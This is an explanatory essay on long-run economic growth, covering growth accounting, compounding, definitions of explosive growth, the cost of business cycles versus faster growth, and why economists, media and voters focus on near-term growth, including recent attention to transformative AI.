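# Long-run economic growth: why its drivers get little discussion, and what could change its course

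## Growth rates, levels and what a break in the trend would be

Economic growth is the rise in an economy's output of goods and services. From one year to the next, output moves with recessions, wars, oil prices and interest rates. Over decades those movements mostly cancel out and leave a trend, whose steepness determines how rich people are a century later. In the United States, the usual example of a rich economy, income per person has followed a steady trend of about 2 percent growth a year for some 150 years. Whether that trend could speed up or slow down depends on ideas, population and machines. The answer also depends partly on what "faster growth" means, because people use the phrase for several mathematically different things.

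### What economists measure

The standard measure of output is gross domestic product, which Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* (2026) defines as the total value added from producing goods and services in a country or region each year. Statisticians adjust the figures for inflation and, to compare countries, convert them into international dollars, a hypothetical currency that buys the same quantity of goods everywhere. The sum over all countries is gross world product. Its early values are reconstructions. Our World in Data uses World Bank figures from 1990 onwards and extends them backwards with growth rates from two databases named after the economic historian Angus Maddison.

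As Davidson (2021) points out in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, gross world product equals the number of people multiplied by their average income. It can double because there are twice as many people or because average income doubles. When growth rates are small, they roughly add up, so 1 percent more people and 2 percent more income per person make about 3 percent more output. If a country's output and population both grow at 1 percent a year, it produces more every year but its average income stays the same.

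Frontier growth is the growth of income per person in the countries with the most advanced technology. Economists treat it separately because these countries cannot grow by copying more advanced ones, as other countries can. China, Japan and South Korea had long stretches of very fast growth, but Harford (2025) notes in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* that they were catching up with richer societies.

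Economists usually measure technology by total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. They can't observe it directly, so they infer it from the equation Y = A K^α L^(1−α), where Y is output, K is capital (machines and buildings), L is labour, α is about one third and A is total factor productivity. The growth of A is the part of output growth that growth in capital and labour doesn't explain. For example, if output and capital both grow at 3 percent a year and labour grows at 1 percent, productivity grows at 3 − (1/3 × 3) − (2/3 × 1), or about 1.3 percent a year.

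Output per worker in that example rose by 2 percent, and the other 0.7 points came from more machines per worker. In the standard theory, firms add those machines because better technology has made them worth buying. *The Facts of Economic Growth* (Jones 2016) therefore uses a version of the calculation that credits technology with the investment it brings about, which raises technology's contribution from 1.3 points to 2. By that method, total factor productivity supplied 2.0 points of the 2.5 percent annual growth in output per hour in American private business between 1948 and 2013. Better education and other changes in the workforce supplied 0.3, and a rise in capital relative to output only 0.1. Most growth is therefore attributed to total factor productivity, which is calculated as a remainder and so also includes anything besides technology that makes an economy more or less efficient.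 Economists have long called it the "measure of our ignorance".

### The arithmetic of compounding

An income that grows at a rate g per year becomes (1 + g)^t times as large after t years. It doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, which at low rates is approximately 70 divided by the growth rate in percent.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Multiple after 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 70 years | 2.7 |
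| 2 percent | 35 years | 7.2 |
| 3 percent | 23 years | 19 |
| 4.7 percent | 15 years | 99 |
| 30 percent | 2.6 years | about 250 billion |

Small differences in growth rates matter a good deal over a century. At 1.5 percent a year people end up 4.4 times as rich, and at 2.5 percent almost 12 times. A country that wants to be twice as rich in 15 years needs 4.7 percent a year, which is more than double the frontier's usual pace but far below the rates in the more dramatic scenarios. In Harford's illustration, some 34 years of growth at 20 percent would make children about 500 times richer than their parents. The last row of the table is mainly a warning that a forecast of 30 percent growth is incomplete without a duration, since nobody expects such a rate to last for a century.

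### Two facts to explain

American income per person rose from around $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014, after inflation. That is nearly a 17-fold increase, almost exactly what growth of 2 percent a year would produce over 144 years. Jones breaks the record into shorter periods, and average annual growth differs little between them: 1.76 percent from 1870 to 1929, 2.23 percent from 1929 to 2007, 2.50 percent in the postwar boom of 1950 to 1973 and 1.82 percent in the two decades after that boom. Income per person fell by nearly 20 percent in four years during the Great Depression, but by 1939 it was passing its old peak.

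Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a longer companion report, notes that growth rates have been less constant in England and in Western Europe as a whole than in the United States. Some of the steadiness may therefore reflect the United States more than frontier economies in general.

Gross world product has grown by about 3 percent a year since 1900, in Davidson's summary, and so has doubled every 20 to 30 years. World growth has varied more around its average than American growth has. OECD's *The World Economy* gives 3.9 percent a year for 1950 to 1998, against 1.6 percent for 1820 to 1950. World income per person grew by 1.72 percent a year between 1900 and 2016, according to HumanProgress' *Global income is rising*, and population growth accounts for most of the rest of the growth in world product. Current figures are close to the long-run average.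 In October 2026 the International Monetary Fund put world growth at 3.5 percent for 2025 and forecast 3.1 percent for 2026, as reported in Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026).

The 2 percent trend is puzzling because electric light, the combustion engine, antibiotics, transistors and the internet all arrived without visibly changing its slope. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a blog post on a recent article by Jones, takes this as a reason to doubt that the next big technology will change it either. The post also raises the possibility that this extraordinary run of inventions was needed just to keep growth at 2 percent. If so, the trend has depended on a succession of major inventions, and nothing guarantees that they will keep coming. The trend alone can't show which reading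 is right.

Jones observes that all modern theories of growth "are designed with this fact [steady growth] in mind". Growth theory therefore can't settle the question just by reproducing the trend, because the people who built the models already knew about it.

### Five things that people call faster growth

Economists distinguish level effects, which make people richer once, from growth effects, which change how fast they keep getting richer. The table below gives an invented income path for each of five distinct cases, ranging from the smallest level effect to the most extreme growth effect. Income starts at 100 and would grow by 2 percent a year without any change.

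| Path | Year 10 | Year 40 | Year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change: 2 percent throughout | 122 | 221 | 724 |
| One-off rise in level: 7 percent richer at the start, then 2 percent a year | 130 | 236 | 775 |
| Temporary spurt: 4 percent for ten years, then 2 percent | 148 | 268 | 880 |
| Lasting step up: 3 percent throughout | 134 | 326 | 1,922 |
| Rising rate: 2 percent in the first year, then 0.1 points more each year | 127 | 470 | about 80,000 |
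| Infinity at a finite date: the rate starts at 2 percent and rises in proportion to income | 125 | 500 | none: infinite at year 50 |

If AI cut the price of all software to zero, the boost to output would be a one-off, because the price could not fall any further. Conversable Economist uses this example to show that even a total success would have limits. Software spending is about 2 percent of the American economy, so the boost would be finite.

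A temporary rise in the growth rate is easy to mistake for a permanent one while it lasts. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) works through a case in which AI adds 7 percent to output over ten years. Growth runs at 2.74 percent a year for that decade instead of 2.07 percent, then returns to 2.07 percent. The economy is permanently about 7 percent larger than it would have been, so this is a level effect spread over ten years. In another of the paper's paths, growth rises by 0.12 points, to 2.19 percent, and stays there. Output on this path takes about 56 years to overtake output on the first, and the gap keeps widening after that.

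The standard example of a lasting increase in the growth rate is the Industrial Revolution, which raised global growth from near zero to over 2 percent a year, according to *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020).

Growth is superexponential when its rate keeps rising. In one of the steeper scenarios in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, the growth rate rises linearly from 2.07 percent to 18 percent over twenty years, and output increases more than sixfold. Davidson uses the term for any growth whose rate increases over time, but Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, also requires the rate to eventually pass every fixed level. Growth whose rate crept up from 2 percent towards a ceiling of 4 percent would be superexponential only under Davidson's definition.

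Ten years of data would be a poor guide to which of these paths a country was on. In year 10 the spurt is well ahead, while the two paths that lead by year 40 and eventually leave all the others behind are still below even the one-off rise.

### Why infinity is not a forecast

In the last row of the table, the growth rate doubles whenever income doubles, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The first takes 25 years, the next 12.5, then 6.25, and the infinite series adds up to 50 years. Income in year t is 100 / (1 − t/50), and the denominator reaches zero at t = 50.

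Growth economists often write the change in technology, or in output, as k A^r, where A is the current level and k is a constant. If r is 1, growth is exponential at a fixed rate. If r is below 1, growth is slower than exponential. For any r above 1, the path is a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. The table's example has r equal to 2.

Ord, writing about AI systems that improve their successors, uses the same equations and shows that whether accelerating growth becomes infinite at a finite date depends on the choice of formula. With A log(A) in place of A^r, the growth rate still rises without limit, but A remains finite at every date. Suppose the first doubling takes 25 years, the second 25/2 years, the third 25/3, and so on. The doublings keep getting shorter, but the total time they take has no upper bound.

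Ord's second point, which applies more directly to the real world, is that each turn of a feedback loop takes time, whether the loop runs through designing a chip or training a new AI model. If there is a minimum time per turn, only finitely many turns can happen before any given date. Each turn adds a finite amount, so the total at that date is also finite, however large the gains per turn.

Trammell and Korinek note that physics rules out infinite output in finite time, and that exponential growth cannot go on forever either. They are interested in whether the economy could follow a path towards infinite output for a while, until it is constrained by land, energy or some other limit that has not recently held back growth. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also treats infinite output as impossible but a strong acceleration as possible. Ord compares the point at which output would become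 infinite to singularities in physics, which show where a model must stop applying and something it left out must take over. A hyperbola that fits for only a few decades may still describe a very large rise in output, since most of the rise comes near the end.

Davidson lists the prediction of infinite output among the objections to models that predict very fast growth. This objection rules out the last stretch of the curve, but it is much weaker against the stretch before. How far growth could accelerate there depends on which limit binds first, and how soon.

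### Explosive growth, and breaks in either direction

Davidson defines explosive growth as growth of gross world product above 30 percent a year, about ten times the recent rate. At 30 percent, output would double every two to three years, but it would not have to become infinite. Electrification took from 1880 to 1950 in Britain and the United States, and Davidson calculates that it would have taken seven years at ten times the speed. Some fields, such as fundamental physics, could advance no faster than now, as long as total output grew ten times as fast.

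Growth is explosive if it exceeds 30 percent a year, whether or not the rate itself is rising. Output that grew by a constant 31 percent a year would be explosive but not superexponential. The hyperbola in the table is superexponential from the start, but its growth does not pass 30 percent until the 47th year.

Growth could rise well above its 2 percent trend without reaching 30 percent a year, or it could slow down. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, thinks it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will speed growth up, despite 150 steady years. *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* gives reasons to expect a slowdown. Part of recent American growth came from rising education and from a rising share of investment going into ideas. Neither can rise forever, and population growth is slowing. Davidson takes seriously the possibility that by 2100 the world economy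 will double only every 50 years or so, which is growth of about 1.4 percent a year. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in a later version of their review, write that near-constant growth "is not a fact of nature" but has held for particular countries over a particular period.

World growth of 30 percent would be obvious within a year or two, but a fall in frontier growth from 2 percent to 1.5 percent would be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations for a long time. American growth, for example, ran half a point above its trend for 23 years after 1950 and then came back down. Yet if growth stayed half a point lower for a century, people would end up with about 40 percent less income than under the old trend.

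## How much attention long-run growth receives, compared with what is at stake

A half-percentage-point change in annual growth is hard to notice over a decade but makes a large difference over a century. This makes it plausible that people neglect long-run growth, but doesn't prove that they do. A subject is neglected when it gets little attention relative to its importance, so economists could fill whole journals with a subject and still neglect it. Testing whether long-run growth is neglected requires measuring both its importance and the attention it gets, and economists have worked much harder on measuring its importance.

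### What recessions cost

The economist Robert Lucas, in *Macroeconomic Priorities*, a lecture from 2003, asked how much consumption people would give up to be rid of the business cycle, the run of booms and recessions around the trend. The lecture updated a calculation from 1987. It imagines one consumer whose spending grows along a trend but fluctuates randomly around it. It then finds the permanent percentage rise in consumption that would make this person as well off as a perfectly smooth path with the same average. The answer is approximately ½γσ², where γ measures aversion to risk and σ is the standard deviation of consumption around its trend. (This σ is unrelated to the elasticity of substitution, for which economists use the same letter.)

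For American consumption per person between 1947 and 2001, σ was 0.032, so consumption was typically about 3 percent above or below trend. With γ set to 1, the formula gives 0.0005, or 0.05 percent. Someone who spends $50,000 a year would pay about $25 a year to eliminate recessions and booms.

The figure is so small because the good years nearly make up for the bad ones. When γ is 1, well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, so losing 3.2 percent of consumption lowers it only slightly more than gaining 3.2 percent raises it. For a person who alternates between the two, the average loss is equivalent to about 0.05 percent of consumption.

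*The cost of business cycles and the benefits of stabilization* (Barlevy, 2005) reports that Lucas's original 1987 figure was smaller still, at 0.008 percent. In 1987 Lucas measured fluctuations around a trend line that bends with the data, which lowered σ to 0.013. Both figures estimate the gain from removing every fluctuation. Lucas doubts that better monetary and fiscal policy could or should remove more than 30 percent of the variability.

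### What faster growth is worth

The lecture compares the 0.05 percent with the gains from tax reform. Abolishing American taxes on income from capital, for example, would be worth perhaps a permanent 2 to 4 percent of consumption, after subtracting what people give up while the extra capital accumulates. This reform raises the level of consumption rather than its long-run growth rate, but the same method can put a value on faster growth.

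Suppose income grows at 2.1 percent a year for 50 years instead of 2 percent, and then returns to 2 percent. It is more than 0.05 percent above its old path within the first year. By year 50 it is about 5 percent above, and it stays there. Setting that 5 percent directly against Lucas's 0.05 percent would be unfair, though, because the benefit of faster growth builds up slowly while the benefit of abolishing recessions starts at once. To put them on the same footing, let x be the immediate and permanent rise in consumption that people would value equally. With γ equal to 1,

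ln(1 + x) = Δ × β(1 − β^50) / (1 − β),

where Δ is the extra growth, about 0.00098 in logarithms, and β is the weight people put on next year's well-being relative to this year's. At the 1987 calculation's β of 0.95, x is 1.7 percent, more than 30 times the value of abolishing the business cycle. At a more patient 0.99 it is 3.9 percent. An extra half point of growth for 50 years would be worth 9 percent even with the lower β.

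These numbers measure what is at stake, assuming someone knows how to make growth faster, and they leave out the cost of doing so. They are only part of what a government or a researcher choosing a topic would need to know.

### Objections to the 0.05 percent

Many economists think Lucas's figure is too low. One reason is that shares have historically returned about 6 percentage points a year more than bonds, which suggests investors dislike risk far more than a γ of 1 implies. Thomas Tallarini raised γ to about 100 to match that gap and got a cost of 10 percent of consumption. Lucas answers that nobody finds such extreme caution anywhere else, for instance in the insurance people buy or the extra pay they demand in occupations with risky earnings.

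Fernando Alvarez and Urban Jermann avoided the dispute over γ by estimating the price of risk directly from financial markets. They estimated that people would give up around 30 percent of consumption to remove all variability around the trend, but only about 0.3 percent to remove cycles of eight years or less. Barlevy interprets this to mean that investors mostly fear a change in trend growth. The stock-market evidence is therefore stronger support for the importance of long-run growth than for the importance of recessions.

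Averages also understate the harm to people who lose their jobs. If total consumption falls by 2 percent because a few households lose a third of theirs, a calculation based on the total misses most of the harm. In a model with realistic inequality and unemployment, Per Krusell and Anthony Smith found that removing the business cycle brought an average gain of only 0.1 percent, but a gain of about 4 percent for unemployed people with little wealth. The average gain is much larger if losing a job permanently lowers earnings; Tom Krebs estimated it at 7.5 percent.

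Recessions could also slow long-run growth. *The Cost of Business Cycles Under Endogenous Growth* (Barlevy, 2004) argues that economic swings can lower the growth rate of consumption, causing a loss at least about a hundred times Lucas's original estimate. In this model, investment that arrives in bursts produces less growth than the same amount spread evenly. Lucas calls the idea promising but objects that the result depends on how quickly the returns to a burst of investment diminish, and that there is little evidence about this. If the argument is right, recessions do most of their harm by slowing long-run growth. By the formula above, a loss of 7.5 percent is about equal to losing 0.4 points of annual growth.

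| Calculation | Value, percent of consumption |
|---|---|
| Lucas, 1987 version | 0.008 |
| Lucas, 2003 version | 0.05 |
| Krusell and Smith: unequal households, average gain | 0.1 |
| Alvarez and Jermann: market prices, cycles up to eight years | 0.3 |
| Krebs: permanent losses of earnings | 7.5 |
| Barlevy: swings reduce growth | 7.5 to 8 |
| Tallarini: extreme aversion to risk | 10 |
| *For comparison:* 0.1 points more growth for 50 years | 1.7 |
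| *For comparison:* 0.5 points more growth for 50 years | 9 |

Reis, who allows for the effect of uncertainty on saving and investment, estimates 0.5 to 5 percent, in the middle of this very wide range. On the higher estimates, abolishing recessions would be worth more than an extra 0.1 points of growth, so the claim that recessions hardly matter is much too strong. That claim also relies on data that end in 2001, before the 2008 financial crisis, and that come from a period when governments were already trying to stabilize the economy. Barlevy points out that the swings might have been far worse without those efforts.

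Long-run growth still matters a great deal even if recessions do serious harm. Even when people discount the future by 5 percent a year, a change in growth too small to detect for decades is worth as much as some serious estimates of the entire cost of the business cycle, and a change of half a percentage point is worth more than most such estimates.

### How far ahead official forecasts look

The International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* projects about five years ahead, and its headline figures cover the current year and the next. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, looks about two years ahead in its regular *Economic Outlook* but also publishes scenarios to 2060. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget forecasts for Congress, publishes a ten-year outlook and a 30-year projection. Climate researchers look furthest ahead, with five scenarios for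 population, income and other conditions, called the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, that run to 2100.

Official bodies publish figures for the distant future, but mostly for purposes other than forecasting economic growth. The CBO produces its 30-year figures, which now reach 2056, to project the government's finances. The first of the Peter G. Peterson Foundation's *Seven Key Takeaways from the Congressional Budget Office’s February 25, 2026 Projection* (2026) is the size of the national debt. The agency's page *Outlook for the Budget and the Economy* explains that it released the long-term data in 2026 without the usual report. The climate pathways exist to work out emissions and how well societies could cope with warming. In both cases growth at the frontier is mainly an input. None of the five pathways comes anywhere near explosive growth, even though they cover three quarters of a century.

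### What economists and newspapers write about

There seems to be no good count of news stories or journal papers by how far into the future their subject lies. The closest substitutes sort papers by subject or method. In *Economics Research in the Twenty-First Century*, Gomes (2025) gave three keywords to each of 11,356 articles published in seven leading journals between 2000 and 2024. Business cycles account for 426 articles and monetary policy for 428, just under 4 percent each, so neither dominates these journals. Economic growth has its own keyword, but it would cover papers on Victorian cotton mills as well as papers on incomes in 2100.

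Among the history papers, Gomes counts 19 on the Great Depression and the New Deal and 17 on the Industrial Revolution and the rise of capitalism. The worst modern slump has thus received slightly more papers in these journals than the largest known break in growth, though the numbers are too small to conclude much from. A clearer pattern is that research follows events. Papers on financial crises multiplied after 2008, and papers on epidemics did after 2020.

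*Macroeconomic Research, Present and Past* (Glandon, Kuttner and colleagues, 2021) classifies 1,894 papers by purpose and method, again without recording a time horizon. Its sample covers five specialist macroeconomics journals, but not the *Journal of Economic Growth*. From general journals, it includes only papers with the profession's code for macroeconomics and monetary economics, and growth has a different code. A low count of growth papers in this sample would therefore partly reflect how economists code their papers rather than how much they study growth.

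### The case against neglect

Long-run growth is a prominent subject within economics. Gregory Mankiw writes in his widely used textbook that it is the most important determinant of a nation's economic well-being and matters far more than unemployment, inflation or trade deficits. Paul Romer and William Nordhaus shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics equally, Romer for explaining how an economy generates its own technological progress and Nordhaus for bringing climate change into the analysis of long-run growth. The 2025 prize went to Joel Mokyr, Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt for their work on growth through innovation.

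Economists also study more than past growth. The recent work that Gomes highlights includes papers on how falling birth rates could affect growth, and on automation and artificial intelligence. It is therefore wrong to say that economics in general neglects long-run growth.

Economists have extensively studied why growth began, why some countries are rich and where new technology comes from. They have put much less effort into estimating how fast the most advanced economies will be growing in 50 or 100 years, and how likely that growth is to leave its trend. A theory of innovation helps with both kinds of question, but it doesn't give the probability of leaving the trend. Official projections rarely give one either, since they usually present a single central path or a set of scenarios without probabilities. Such a forecast can leave out a small chance of a very large change even if everyone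 who worked on it takes the possibility seriously.

### The shift since 2025

Attention to a possible break in long-run growth has increased quickly because of AI. In September 2025 the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the main network of American academic economists, held a conference at Stanford on "transformative AI", by which the organisers meant systems that match or exceed the best human minds at almost all intellectual work. They asked each author to assume that such systems exist and to work out what follows for one part of the economy. In *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, which opens the resulting volume, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek repeat what they told participants, that economists "need to radically increase our attention to AI". They call the volume a way to prepare for a radically different future.

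Most of the volume's sixteen papers cover topics other than the growth rate, such as jobs, taxes, market power and the quality of information. The paper that deals most directly with the pace of innovation is by Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones, whose work on the 2 percent trend appears above). He studies the bottlenecks that would remain if intelligence were unlimited. Growth is more prominent in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, by the same three organisers (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025), which puts economic growth first among nine "Grand Challenges".

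The concern reached a much wider group on 13 July 2026, when more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed a short statement, "We Must Act Now". The signatories include sixteen Nobel laureates (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026) and the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic (Lichtenberg, *Fortune*, 2026). According to the statement, AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could bring about a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution" in far less time (quoted in Guggenheim). The signatories call for research into the economics of transformative AI and for "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer it (reproduced in MIT Stone Center, *We Must Act Now*, 2026).

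The signatures show that many prominent economists now consider a break worth preparing for, but not that they expect one. The statement's key verbs are "may" and "could", and it gives no growth rate. Daron Acemoglu signed it two years after publishing one of the lowest estimates of AI's effect on productivity. Tom Cunningham, one of the organisers, compared the situation to driving in fog. The other three organisers were Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek again, so the conference, the research agenda and the statement are less independent than they look.

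The new attention also covers only a rapid change in growth that AI might cause within about ten years. The possibility of a slow decline in frontier growth over the rest of the century has prompted no comparable appeal.

Official forecasts have moved much less. In its ten-year outlook of February 2026, CBO expects the spread of generative AI to raise productivity growth, by 0.1 percentage points a year according to AEI, a Washington think tank. It expects the economy as a whole to grow by 1.8 percent a year until 2036. This forecast doesn't contradict the July statement, because CBO needs a central estimate to base a budget on, while the signatories are worried about an outcome far from that estimate.

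## Why commentators concentrate on the near term

The CBO publishes a ten-year outlook because Congress has to pass budgets. Much other economic commentary is similarly short-term because somebody needs it soon, will pay for it, or will read it. Other explanations concern how people perceive slow change, how little anyone knows about distant growth, and the habits of economists. Some of these are good reasons to concentrate on the next few years, and others are mistakes.

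### Slow change and the news

*The Structure of Foreign News* (Galtung and Ruge, 1965) lists twelve factors that affect whether an event becomes news. The first, called frequency, is the time an event needs to unfold and acquire meaning. A newspaper is more likely to report an event if that time matches the gap between issues. A murder happens between one morning's paper and the next, so a reporter can tell the whole story the following day. Building a dam takes years, and newspapers ignore it until the dam opens.

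Long-run growth makes a poor news story because it is so gradual. Growth of 2 percent a year raises an annual income of $50,000 by less than $3 from one day to the next. The release of quarterly GDP figures, by contrast, is an event on a particular date, and most of the difference between one release and the next comes from short-run fluctuations.

Galtung and Ruge also thought that newspapers prefer the unexpected, which makes them less likely to cover a trend that continues as before. They expected bad news to get more coverage partly because bad things happen faster. An aeroplane, for example, takes much longer to build than to crash. A banking crisis can likewise unfold in a week, whereas Americans took 144 years to become 17 times richer.

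The evidence for this theory is thin given how famous it is. Galtung and Ruge studied 1,262 press cuttings about crises in Congo, Cuba and Cyprus. They stressed that they had hypothesised their factors rather than demonstrated them, as Harcup and O'Neill (2001) point out in *What Is News?*. Later interviews with journalists at the *Times* supported several of the factors. But when Harcup and O'Neill read 1,276 prominent stories from three British newspapers of March 1999, they found that reporters had built many of them around issues, trends or even speculation, with little connection to any event.

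An editor can therefore print a story about a slow trend, and Galtung and Ruge expected weeklies and yearbooks to make up for some of what the dailies miss. Their theory plausibly explains daily news but explains almost nothing about academic journals, where an article can take years to write and publish. It also fits how a possible break in growth reached the business press in July 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *We are driving in the fog*, covered it on the day the "We Must Act Now" statement came out. The release gave a slow-moving subject a date, and the Nobel laureates among the signatories gave it the prominent names that Galtung and Ruge thought newspapers look for.

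### Voters and the last year of a term

American voters judge presidents mainly on the economy in the election year, and growth in the first three years of a term has little effect on the result. In *Substituting the End for the Whole*, the economist Andrew Healy and the political scientist Gabriel Lenz (2014) conclude that voters intend to judge a president on total growth over the term, but don't have that figure to hand and use the election year in its place without realising it. Political scientists had two other standard explanations: voters forget the early years, or they consider the latest figures more informative. Healy and Lenz tested both in more than two dozen surveys and experiments between March 2010 and July 2012, according to *Study looks for reason, solutions for voters' short-term view of economic returns* (Maclay, 2014).

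In one experiment, Healy and Lenz showed people graphs of the economy in each year of two presidents' terms, without naming the presidents. People rated the economy of Bill Clinton's first term much more highly than that of Jimmy Carter's term, although Carter's had higher total growth and higher income throughout. When the researchers also showed them total growth, people stopped giving extra weight to the final year.

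A 2012 YouGov poll gives an idea of the effect's size. Lenz asked people to rate the economy on a four-point scale, first over the whole period since 2008 and then in 2009, 2010, 2011 and "these days". With the other ratings held constant, people who rated the current economy one point higher rated the whole period 0.44 points higher. The corresponding figure for 2011 was only 0.15. Lenz concedes that some people may have taken "these days" to cover much of Barack Obama's term, so the experiments are better evidence than the poll.

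Not all the evidence suggests that voters are short-sighted. *Economic voting behavior* (Shen, Jin and colleagues, 2024) studied 595 elections in 70 countries and found that growth in the best year of a term affected the government's vote more than growth in the election year did. *Digging into the Pocketbook* (Healy, Persson and Snowberg) matched Swedish voters to their income records and found no evidence that they responded short-sightedly to their own incomes.

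Where voters do give too much weight to the last year of a term, politicians have a reason to do the same. Richard Nixon pressed the chair of the Federal Reserve to stimulate the economy before the 1972 election, and critics blamed that policy for the inflation that followed. But this bias explains little about the neglect of growth over decades, because a voter who weighed every year of a term equally would still consider only four years.

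Healy and Lenz attribute voters' focus on election-year growth to the way government agencies and the media report growth, since they publish recent changes and rarely give totals (Lenz 2014, *Voters Focus on Election Year Economic Growth*). This reporting may matter more for long-run growth than the voting itself. People may also substitute recent changes for totals when they think about a generation or a century, but the experiments covered only single terms.

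### Who pays for a forecast

Central banks set interest rates to steer inflation over roughly the next two or three years, so they need forecasts for that period. An accurate forecast for the next quarter can earn a fund manager money within that quarter, but a manager whose clients can leave at the end of the year has little use for even a perfect forecast for 2076.

Short forecasts are also much easier to check. Over 50 years, a forecaster can make 25 two-year forecasts and learn from each result, while a single 50-year forecast gives one result, probably after the forecaster has retired, and even that may be unclear. Suppose annual growth varies randomly by about 2 percentage points around its average. The average over n years then has a standard error of 2/√n points. To distinguish a trend of 1.5 percent from one of 2 percent with the usual statistical confidence, the half-point gap has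 to be about two standard errors, which takes (2 × 2 / 0.5)², or 64, years of data.

Tom Cunningham, an economist who later helped organise the July 2026 statement, complained about the shortage of forecasts in an October 2025 blog post, *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (Cunningham, 2025). He knew of only two concrete economic forecasts that allowed for AI as capable as people. He proposed paying a couple of dozen graduate students to write explicit five-page forecasts, with prizes for the most compelling. That might produce more forecasts, but those about distant decades would still take decades to score.

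Customer demand probably explains most of what banks and forecasting firms publish, but much less of what tenured professors publish, because they can choose their own subjects.

### Compounding, and a rate that hardly changes

People badly underestimate compound growth. In *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people the start of a fast-growing series and asked them to extend it by intuition. Often two thirds of them gave an answer less than a tenth of the correct one. The error was larger for faster growth, and explaining exponential growth beforehand didn't help. The economists Matthew Levy and Joshua Tasoff (2016) estimated from a representative sample that about a third of Americans ignore compounding altogether.

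Growth of 2 percent a year multiplies incomes by 7.2 in a century, but someone who ignores compounding expects them only to triple. Another half point of growth would make people 63 percent richer after 100 years than they would otherwise be. This person would expect 17 percent and so miss most of the gain. The error is even larger in dramatic scenarios such as twenty years of growth at 30 percent, which would multiply output by 190, compared with 7 if growth didn't compound.

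This bias probably contributes to public indifference, though the experiments tested people's arithmetic rather than their interest in economic growth. It can't explain much about economists, who calculate compound growth with a formula.

The steadiness of the trend probably matters more to economists. Researchers learn what causes growth by comparing times and places where it differs. They can compare recessions, which vary in depth, and poor countries, whose growth rates vary enormously. Frontier growth has stayed close to 2 percent for 150 years, which leaves little variation to explain. It is reasonable to study something else for that reason, but the steady trend doesn't justify assuming that the rate can't change.

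Tamay Besiroglu, a researcher on the economics of AI, suspects that many economists do assume this. In *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, he argues that they anchor on roughly the last 50 years, when the data are best and growth has stayed between 2 and 3 percent. They treat this steady growth almost as a physical law. Besiroglu gives no data on what economists believe, but his suspicion is plausible because modern growth theorists designed their models to reproduce steady growth.

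### Thin data and weak levers

Anyone who looks further back must rely on much weaker evidence. According to Besiroglu, much of the data on early growth comes from population estimates that Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones made in the 1970s, and nobody has produced anything much better since. Even the modern record contains less information than its length suggests. By Besiroglu's rough reckoning, a well-known estimate of how quickly new ideas are getting harder to find rests on the equivalent of three data points.

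Governments also know of few policies that would change frontier growth. In 1995 the economists Nancy Stokey and Sergio Rebelo pointed out that American income taxes had risen steeply in the early 1940s and stayed high, without any visible change in the long-run growth rate. Officials can tell a finance minister a good deal about next year's deficit, but they can't say with confidence how to raise growth in 2076.

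But a policy can matter a great deal without having a visible effect. Under the same assumptions as before, it would take 400 years of national data to confirm an increase of 0.2 points in average growth, and even 0.1 points is valuable if it lasts for decades. Some policies may therefore be effective even though no one could identify them from national averages. The weak influence of known policies on growth is a good reason for a minister to work on other things, but it also gives researchers a reason to look for better policies.

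### Economists and the hypothetical of human-level AI

Slow changes in growth are hard to see and influence, but explosive growth would be a large, rapid change. The explanations for why economists paid it little attention before 2025 are therefore different and mostly concern AI.

Carl Shulman, a researcher whose ideas have influenced leading figures in AI, gives one reason commentators concentrate on the near term in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. When asked what would happen if machines could do every human job, many economists assume something closer to existing technology without saying so. They object that firms would still need people for marketing, management or entrepreneurship. But those are human jobs, so the machines in the question could do them too.

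Shulman says that several capable economists who first dismissed explosive growth had assumed that AI would fail at many jobs. Some changed their views considerably once they considered the case as stated. Others replied that the scenario was too different from current technology to be interesting. Healy and Lenz found that voters made a similar mistake by answering an easier question than the one they meant to answer.

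Shulman thinks economists acquired this habit for a good reason. For generations they have had to explain that machines don't cause lasting mass unemployment, because workers who lose one job can move to another and total output rises. Predictions of a leisured future were also exaggerated, as working hours have fallen much less than John Maynard Keynes imagined. After correcting the same error in students every year, economists can develop what Shulman calls an "allergic reaction" to any claim that machines will do everything. Their usual answer assumes there is other work that machines can't do, which would no longer be true with human-level AI.

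Besiroglu makes a similar diagnosis, comparing the habit to an overactive immune system, but concedes that economists are right 99.9 percent of the time when they reject claims of this kind. With that record, their skepticism deserves some weight even in a case that looks different, though the record comes from machines that replaced only part of human work.

Published estimates show a similar gap between current and future AI. Cunningham points out that two prominent forecasts from 2024 effectively assume that AI will not improve. Daron Acemoglu's is 0.06 percent a year, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel's is 1 percent. It is sensible to estimate what existing technology will do, but a mistake to treat the result as a forecast of what AI will do over the next ten years.

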